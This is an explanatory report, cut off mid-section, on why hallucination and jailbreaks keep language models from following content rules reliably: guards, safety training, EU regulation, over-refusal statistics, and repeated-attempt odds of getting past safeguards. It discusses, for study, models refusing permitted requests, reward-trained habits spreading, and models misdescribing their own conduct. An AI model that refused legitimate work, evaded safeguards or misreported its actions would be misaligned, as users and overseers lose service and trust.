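# Hallucination and jailbreaks as obstacles to enforcing content rules on language models

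## Content rules for language models and what it means to enforce them reliably

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it already has. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, and people use them to look things up, write software, draft letters and get advice. The companies that build the models, the businesses that put them into their own products and, increasingly, governments set content rules, which state what a model may or may not output. Examples include a ban on help with building weapons, a ban on defamation, and a shop's rule that its customer-service bot never discuss a competitor.

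Hallucinations and jailbreaks keep language models from following content rules consistently. A model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact, which can happen even without provocation. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that a user designs to make the model break its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes both problems as unsolved. Current systems sometimes fabricate information, and although attacks have become harder, users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Both failures result from how developers make these models and how the models generate text.

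### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes the basic cycle. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of its second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. Because every later probability depends on the early tokens, an answer that opens with an apology will probably go on to be a refusal.

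Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. If the software samples according to these probabilities, about 8 answers in 100 will name Sydney. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. Halving it from its standard value squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which lowers Sydney to about 0.8%. Always taking the most probable token would remove the randomness, but the answer would still depend on how the question is worded, because different wording produces different probabilities and may make another token the most probable.

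The probabilities come from training. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the long opening stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that come next in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the open web and can run to hundreds of terabytes, and Ji and colleagues note that even the developers do not fully know what it contains. A pretrained model is good at continuing text in the manner of its sources, but it has no built-in way to check whether the continuation is true or harmful. The reasoning systems of 2025 and 2026 write out intermediate steps before answering, which has improved their mathematics and science considerably, but those steps are also generated text.

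Later, in safety training, developers teach the model to refuse or redirect requests that break content rules. They may train it further on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of trial and error in which people rank sample outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Training then adjusts the main model's weights so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors to create and label the examples for one such project in 2022. Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, replaces most of the human labels with a list of written principles, which another model uses to evaluate and revise the outputs.

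### Why a trained rule is a tendency and not a line of code

A programmer can stop an ordinary program from printing a certain word by adding a line of code that checks for it, and the computer executes that line every time. A language model has no such line, since deep learning models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". Even when the developer starts from written principles, as in Constitutional AI, training works by changing the model's weights, which determine how probable each output is.

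Suppose safety training has raised the chance of a refusal to 99.5% for one forbidden question in its usual wording. The model would still begin an answer in about five of every thousand samples. For an unusual wording of the same question, the chance of a refusal might be 99.9% or 60%, and the developer can find out only by testing. In December 2023, Ji and colleagues called the available techniques "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" and concluded that none of them could guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output. The techniques have improved since then, but training still works by shifting probabilities.

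A harmless case shows in unusual detail how a trained habit can spread beyond the conditions it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

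OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This seems to be partly because some of the model's own outputs, including the habit, were used as examples to imitate in later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it showed the habit too.

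This is a company's account of its own model, and it concerns a verbal tic, not a safety rule. But developers use the same kind of reward training to teach models to refuse. If a reward for playful style can affect a model's behavior outside the condition it was meant for, a reward for refusing may also lead the model to refuse requests that no rule forbids. The goblin case is not evidence of the opposite fault, where a model trained to refuse fails to do so in a situation the training never covered.

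### Where a rule can enter the system

Developers can remove unwanted material from the pretraining data before training begins. A model is extremely unlikely to output a word that never appeared in its training data. However, the effects of filtering are hard to predict at the scale of pretraining. Ji and colleagues cite a study in which filtering made one model less likely to generate harmful text but also made it perform consistently worse on standard tests. Crude filters have also removed text written in dialects and text by and about minority groups, along with the abuse they were meant to catch.

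The next opportunity to introduce a content rule is safety training, followed by written instructions. A business that builds a product on a model normally begins every conversation with a system prompt, a text that tells the model what role to play and what to avoid. Changing this text requires no retraining, so it is the quickest place to put a rule. But the model processes the instructions as tokens, much as it processes the user's words. Whether it follows them depends on what it learned about instructions in training, so a rule in the system prompt also makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

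A guard, by contrast, is a separate program, often itself a language model, that inspects prompts before the model receives them, or outputs before the user does, and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) encountered such a guard while studying how models answer questions about politicians. An existing collection of answers from Google's Gemini came from a version with every adjustable safety filter switched off. Ordinary users of the app cannot switch these filters off, so the researchers ran all the questions again with the filters at their default setting. The two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the filters' effect, but the fact that the filters can be switched off shows that such a guard is separate from the model's weights.

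The same researchers sort refusals by their likely origin. Error messages and stock sentences that recur word for word across unrelated questions probably come from a guard. The other refusals vary in wording and give some context, and the researchers attribute them to training. Because the model samples its text, a trained refusal can appear on one attempt and not on the next. The researchers rely on these outward signs because outsiders cannot inspect most providers' systems.

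Finally, a developer that monitors use can enforce its rules by restricting or closing the accounts of people who keep breaking them. This doesn't change the model's outputs, but it limits who can request more of them. It works only where the developer runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them without monitoring. For all types of systems, it recommends layering several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

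### Who sets the rules

Developers publish usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, prohibits, among other things, defamation, fraud, political campaigning, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, credit and medicine without human review. It also prohibits circumventing the company's safeguards. Users who break the rules may lose access, and they can appeal. OpenAI may allow a particular partner an otherwise prohibited use, case by case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar provision for contracts with certain government customers.

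These documents are written for people and list what users must not do. Someone at the company has to turn each item into training examples, instructions or a guard that recognises violations in text. Much can go wrong in that step, before any model is involved.

Deployers, the businesses that put a model into a product, add rules of their own. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) observes that they control different parts of the system from developers. A company that accesses a model over the internet can write a system prompt and add a guard, but it does not hold the weights. OpenAI, deploying its own model, added an instruction to the system prompt when GPT-5.5 brought up goblins in Codex, its coding tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Any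 business can write a similar instruction telling its assistant to avoid certain words.

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots under laws written for other services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this stricter tier, which starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Its search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then submit to independent audits, give outside researchers access to data, and assess and reduce the risks its service poses in areas such as illegal content, harm to minors, users' mental well-being and elections. EMARKETER's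 *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of annual global turnover.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of web pages but not its chat function. She adds that being designated a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine leave the question open. The decision does not appear to separate the product's functions, and the law extends the risk assessment to "related systems", which might include the chat function. In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service and claims the power to investigate related systems "where applicable". That wording fits Vermeulen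 and Lemoine's more cautious reading, and the Commission will have to settle the question through its supervision.

The European duties require OpenAI to find and reduce risks, but they don't list sentences that ChatGPT may not produce. A company can do this well even if some bad outputs still get through. A separate EU law, the AI Act, already imposes risk-management duties on OpenAI, as Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface notes in BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). China is stricter, holding providers liable for the outputs themselves and requiring them to test their models against a detailed standard.

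### What one has to know to apply a rule

Content rules differ in how much a person or program must know to tell whether an output breaks them. Four kinds are worth separating because hallucination and jailbreaks affect them differently.

A rule of form concerns the characters on the page. OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex is close to a pure example, because checking an answer for the banned words requires only the answer and the list. A guard that searches for a fixed string will find it every time, but the rule may still not capture what its author wanted. When OpenAI looked for further creature words in its training data, it identified raccoons and pigeons as part of the tic but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A search for "frog" would have found every use of the word, but most of the results would not have been part of the tic.

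Enforcing a rule about a topic requires recognizing what a text is about. Anthropic used to prohibit all political content, but its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a narrower rule in August 2025. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company replaced the blanket ban with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, because users had complained that the old rule hindered legitimate research and writing. Topics don't have sharp boundaries (is a history of rent control political?), but a reader can usually identify a topic from the text alone.

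A guard can't enforce a rule about truth by checking the text alone. OpenAI forbids using its services for defamation, and a damaging statement about a named person is ordinarily defamatory only if it is false. Two sentences accusing different people of fraud can be identical except for the names, yet one can be accurate reporting and the other libel. A guard needs reliable information about the world to tell them apart. Rules of this kind are the ones that hallucination breaks most directly.

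Rules of purpose or effect depend on what the user intends or what the output is likely to cause. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a person may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech for someone to deliver or brainstorm slogans for someone to say, but not to create campaign emails or messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human reviews every message before it is sent. A paragraph urging people to vote for a candidate could belong to either activity. Whether it breaks the rule depends on how it is used afterwards, which a guard cannot determine from the paragraph alone. Because there are exceptions for approved partners, it also depends on who is asking. The European duties on elections and mental well-being also concern effects, but across a whole population of users, and no one can assess those from a single conversation.

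Many rules mix these kinds. OpenAI's ban on fraud involves both falsehood and intent, and a rule against helping with weapons may start from a topic but has to allow legitimate requests from chemistry students and novelists. Developers are often tempted to replace a rule about purpose with one about topic or form, which is easier to apply but usually catches harmless requests too.

### Missed violations and wrongful blocks

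Enforcement can fail in two ways. In a missed violation, a forbidden output reaches the user. In a wrongful block, which the research literature also calls over-refusal, the system refuses a permitted request or withholds a permitted output. Exact enforcement means that neither ever happens.

A guard can avoid missing any violations by blocking everything, or avoid wrongful blocks by blocking nothing. Guards commonly score how likely a text is to be forbidden and block any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases wrongful blocks. Reducing both errors requires a guard that is better at distinguishing forbidden text from permitted text. For some rules, a mathematical proof shows that no guard can enforce them exactly.

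Because most requests are harmless, even a guard with a low error rate can wrongly block many of them. For example, if 1,000 of a million requests are forbidden and a guard judges 99% of each group correctly, it misses 10 forbidden requests and blocks 9,990 permitted ones. About 91% of the requests it blocks should have been allowed.

Whether a refusal is a wrongful block depends on the rule. Under Anthropic's former ban on political content, refusing a political scientist's request was correct enforcement of an overly broad rule. Under the present rule, the same refusal would be an error. This makes refusals hard for outsiders to interpret. Noels and colleagues analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" a given political figure, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Using another language model to compare each answer with the person's Wikipedia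 page, they classified 3.3% of the answers as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations. The models date from 2024, and the percentages no longer describe current products. Even at the time, nobody could have said how many refusals were wrongful without knowing what each provider meant to forbid. The hallucinations are easier to judge, because if a provider had a rule against false statements about public figures, most of them would have been missed violations.

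### Reliability on average and reliability against a persistent user

A percentage like this measures average reliability, the share of answers that comply over an ordinary mix of requests. Even a very good average leaves many failures at the scale of a popular chatbot. If a system breaks a rule in 0.1% of its answers, it produces about 1,000 violations per million answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on the rule. That many unwanted mentions of goblins would be an annoyance, but false accusations against real people could each lead to a lawsuit.

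Someone trying to get a forbidden output sends a different mix of requests from ordinary users, choosing the wording deliberately and trying something else after each refusal. Ji and colleagues point out that a safeguard's success frequently depends on how dedicated the user is. For such a user, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

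If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. A safeguard that lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1% cuts the figure for 100 attempts to under 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to about 63%. For many forbidden outputs, the user needs only one success, because they can save the text and pass it on.

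Real attempts are not independent. A user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often on later attempts. But a guard that recognises one version of an attack will probably recognise close copies, so trying a hundred variations of a weak attack may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. The value of p is also hard to estimate. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests gives little indication of it, because a persistent user looks for inputs that ordinary requests do not contain.

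A developer can limit the number of attempts more directly than the other factors in the calculation. If a company closes an account after detecting ten violations, the user in the illustration has about a 10% chance of succeeding before needing to open another account. Developers can't impose this limit on models that people run on their own machines.

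## Why language models hallucinate, and how often they still do

A model can hallucinate on the first attempt, even when the user only wants a correct answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

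In one paper, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech traced hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and the way developers score models afterwards. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinations include unsupported statements as well as false ones. If a model's summary adds a detail that isn't in the document, that detail is a hallucination even if it is true. OpenAI's 2025 blog post *Why language models hallucinate* uses a narrower definition that covers only false statements.

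Some hallucinations contradict facts about the world, as the wrong birthdays did, and others contradict the user's prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word contains one. Researchers often call it confabulation when a model lacks the knowledge to answer and its answers change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term this way.

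Hallucination differs from repeating a mistake in the training text, which the developer could in principle prevent by cleaning the data. A reader usually can't tell from the answer which has happened. To isolate hallucination, Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text and show that a model trained on it would still produce false statements. Real training text contains many mistakes, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

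Hallucinating also differs from lying, which is saying something you believe to be false in order to deceive someone. A model can give a wrong birthday just by sampling a date that looks probable. Hallucination differs from fiction too, because a user who asks for a short story wants invented people and events. An invented Nobel laureate is fine in the story but is a hallucination in the answer to a factual question.

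### Writing true statements and recognising them

Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can work out a pet's birthday from its picture. Kalai and colleagues formalise this intuition in a proof that relates writing valid statements to recognising them.

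All the plausible texts a model could write belong to either a set V of valid texts or a set E of errors. The training text contains only members of V. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to members of E.

Now consider a test that the researchers call Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model's own probabilities supply the answers. If the model gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. The share of wrong verdicts is the misclassification rate. The theorem then states that

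error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers the two ways a verdict can be wrong. If the test accepts an error as valid, the model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

If the test rejects a valid text, the model has given that text a probability of at most 1/|E|. A model whose probabilities match the training text overall must put about as much total probability on texts below this threshold as the training text does. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that total is on errors.

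The term δ measures how far the model departs from such a match, as the difference between the probability that the model places above the threshold and the probability that the training text places there. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if it rains on 30% of days and her average forecast is 30%. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling one group of probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that improvement in a sufficiently flexible model.

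A question about one person's birthday illustrates the bound. If we ignore leap years and the option of abstaining, the question has one valid answer and 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model guessing at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also about 99.7%.

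### Facts that appear once in the training text

A model can learn some people's birthdays because they appear in its training text. To estimate how often a model will lack such a fact, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about one in five of her next sightings to be of a new species.

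Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate, the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is 20%. About 20% of new questions from the same distribution will then concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Because answers to such questions in the training text are dates, a calibrated model also answers with a date, which is nearly always wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

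The exact theorem subtracts three small corrections from the singleton rate: 2/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples; and δ, which measures the model's miscalibration. With 364 possible errors and 100 million examples, the first two come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 18%. The result holds with probability at least 99%.

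The theorem assumes a simplified world in which every answer is random and unrelated to the others, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Real users might ask more often about celebrities or their neighbours. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns still largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. That relationship also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since most capitals appear many times in the training text.

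Removing false statements from the training text would not change the result, because the proof already assumes there are none. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not be enough either, since the theorem allows any number of them and still applies to the questions the text answers.

### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Models have often invented references, even though books and papers usually appear in several places, such as publishers' pages, reference lists and the author's own website. Their low singleton rate should make such errors less likely. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models miscount letters for a similar reason. DeepSeek-V3 processes DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes the word out letter by letter and reliably counts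 the letters correctly.

A model can also have the relevant fact and fail to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote biographies that fit two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one of them out. One example describes a physicist who could be Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, but who did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because the training text links him to relativity so often. With web search switched off, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered between 2.5% and 37.2% of the 2,925 questions incorrectly. In many of these cases, the model answered separate questions about the decisive facts correctly.

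Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the full set, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the questions were designed to mislead, but they show that giving a model more facts would not remove every false answer. The researchers attribute the errors to the tempting association being more common in the training text, though they inferred this from the answers and did not observe it inside the models.

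### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train models to be more accurate and to admit uncertainty, which has made hallucinations rarer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks for comparing models hinder further progress. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

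Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, and let abstention still score zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
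|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With the penalty, a model that is 50% sure should abstain and one that is 90% sure should answer. The right value of t depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about an acronym does little, but an invented store policy or a false accusation can do a lot.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose among models and training methods, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions may appear to make a model worse.

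On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. Its newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

The *Nature* version also tests a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On SimpleQA, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also its correct answers from 49% to 42%. The other three models in the experiment also gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the method for all four.

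The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust its caution accordingly. When they did this, the two-answer method improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. It also helped with no penalty, because the second step then picked the better of the two answers.

### Incentives or the nature of the model

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better scoring cannot cure hallucination. In their account, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, learns which tokens tend to occur together but has no access to what they refer to. Where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap with whatever continues the pattern. A token's low probability reflects a lack of precedent in the text, so the model cannot use it as a sign of its own ignorance. Even "I don't know"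 is a learned pattern, which the model produces in contexts resembling those where it learned the phrase. On this view, different rewards might make false answers less frequent, but the model would still have no way to detect when it lacks grounds for an answer.

Their evidence comes from the Licensing Oracle, a program they introduced in an earlier paper. It checks a model's factual claims against a structured body of knowledge and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. An outside check can clearly work on questions it covers, but its success doesn't show that a model can't do part of the job itself.

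The figures for GPT-5-mini suggest that a model can detect its own uncertainty. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty and that it should guess if unsure, it almost never abstained. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The additional answers were therefore right only about 9% of the time, compared with about 43% for the answers it gave without the instruction. So the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, and it could not have picked them out so well without some usable signal of its own uncertainty.

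The rebuttal's doubt that models can judge their uncertainty reliably is better supported. In the *Nature* experiment, four leading models answered under stated rules equivalent to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. Without the two-answer method, all of them scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. They abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough.

Other critics argue that no training method could eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. The 2025 paper extends this result to prompts and abstentions. Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue in 2024 that hallucination is unavoidable, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives two such arguments.

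One of these proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. The proof is valid, but it chooses the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. It shows that no model can be right under every conceivable set of facts, which a model that answers questions about the actual world doesn't need to be.

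The other argument uses undecidable questions, for which no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example, from Turing, is whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could store the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for the rest. Together, the table and the model would be an algorithm that is always right. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

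This proof allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "runs forever". If the model may also abstain, it can avoid every error by leaving infinitely many questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge this option, writing that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness".

Kalai and colleagues reply similarly to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense because it doesn't imitate the proportions of its training text. The lower bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

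But such a system would be of little use as a general assistant. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstention can therefore remove hallucinations, but it leaves questions unanswered, and nobody has shown how few would have to go unanswered for a model as versatile as today's. Incentives evidently matter a great deal, since one added instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's errors, but the four leading models' results suggest that changing the instructions alone will not be enough.

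### Rates measured in 2026

The *Nature* experiment, run in February 2026, directly compared named models. The first four rows below are calculated from its rounded published scores, so the percentages may be off by about a point. None of these models had been told how wrong answers would be scored.

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
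| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have similar error rates, Gemini because it answered more questions correctly and Claude because it declined a third of them. When Claude answered, it was wrong about 45% of the time, almost as often as GPT-5 (47%). The questions are obscure (one asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president), so these rates are not a guide to everyday conversation. The researchers used default settings and warn that the experiment is not a controlled comparison between models. Developers have since released newer models.

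OpenAI's own figures for SimpleQA, from the system card it published with GPT-5, are somewhat different. In these, gpt-5-thinking-mini has an error rate of 26% and an abstention rate of 52%, while o4-mini has rates of 75% and 1%. The contrast between the models is the same, but the abstention rates for what seems to be the same small GPT-5 model differ by 11 points between the two tests, which suggests how much the results can depend on the setup.

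*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of entities and the relations between them, also counts abstentions separately. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the entity accurately in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and abstained in about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated in 58.7% and abstained in under 3%. Some newer models abstained much more often. GPT-5-Mini abstained on 49.7% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 49.4%, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B on 55.9%.

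Rates are lower in programming, where models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models with about 40,000 outputs each. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned. In an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%, and commercial models averaged 5.2%. The lowest rate is therefore about the same as in 2024, although the worst models have improved.

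The ranking depends on whether refusals are counted. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of outputs with an invented package of the five models, 2.15%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 3.39%. But GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the prompts. Among the prompts it did not refuse, its rate was about 3.1%, much closer to Gemini's.

Questions about things that do not exist test most directly whether a model will abstain, because any substantive answer is a hallucination. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the six main models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. This gap means that a model can often identify a term as invented when asked directly, yet still define it when the question assumes it exists. Gemma 3 had the highest overall hallucination rate, at 73.3%, followed by Mistral at 33.9%. Qwen 2.5 had a rate of 9.1%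 and Llama 3.1 8B had 7.3%.

### What search, further training and abstention have fixed

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents from a company's files or the web before it answers. This helps with rare facts, since a birthday that appeared once or never in the training text may be easy to look up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. OpenAI notes that some models now score nearly 100% on SimpleQA, probably with the help of search.

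Search helps less when the answer is not written down anywhere, or when the search returns the wrong documents. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model can take in only a limited amount of retrieved text, so irrelevant passages take up space that useful ones could fill. If the search fails, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. Retrieval also does little to prevent counting mistakes, or errors in which the model has the decisive fact in its context but follows a more familiar association.

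Training on human preferences has reduced some errors that models pick up from their sources, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Teaching a model new facts at this stage can have mixed effects. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

Models also respond well to instructions to abstain, at least in simple settings. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such instructions on 50 questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped hallucinating, but they declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. An additional check outside the model reduced the hallucination rate of the older GPT-3.5-turbo from 6% to 4%. The test was small and the models are now old, so the zero hallucination rates may not hold in open-ended use.

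Needless abstention is the same sort of error as a wrongful block. A business that forbids false statements about its products can make its assistant more cautious, just as it can lower a guard's threshold, but the assistant will then withhold some correct answers. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so part of their low hallucination rate came from general caution rather than a better ability to tell the two apart. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines a question at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

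## How hallucination breaks content rules

Even without an attacker, a model may state a falsehood where a rule requires the truth, invent a rule, report a violation in harmless text, or describe its own conduct incorrectly.

### False statements where a rule requires the truth

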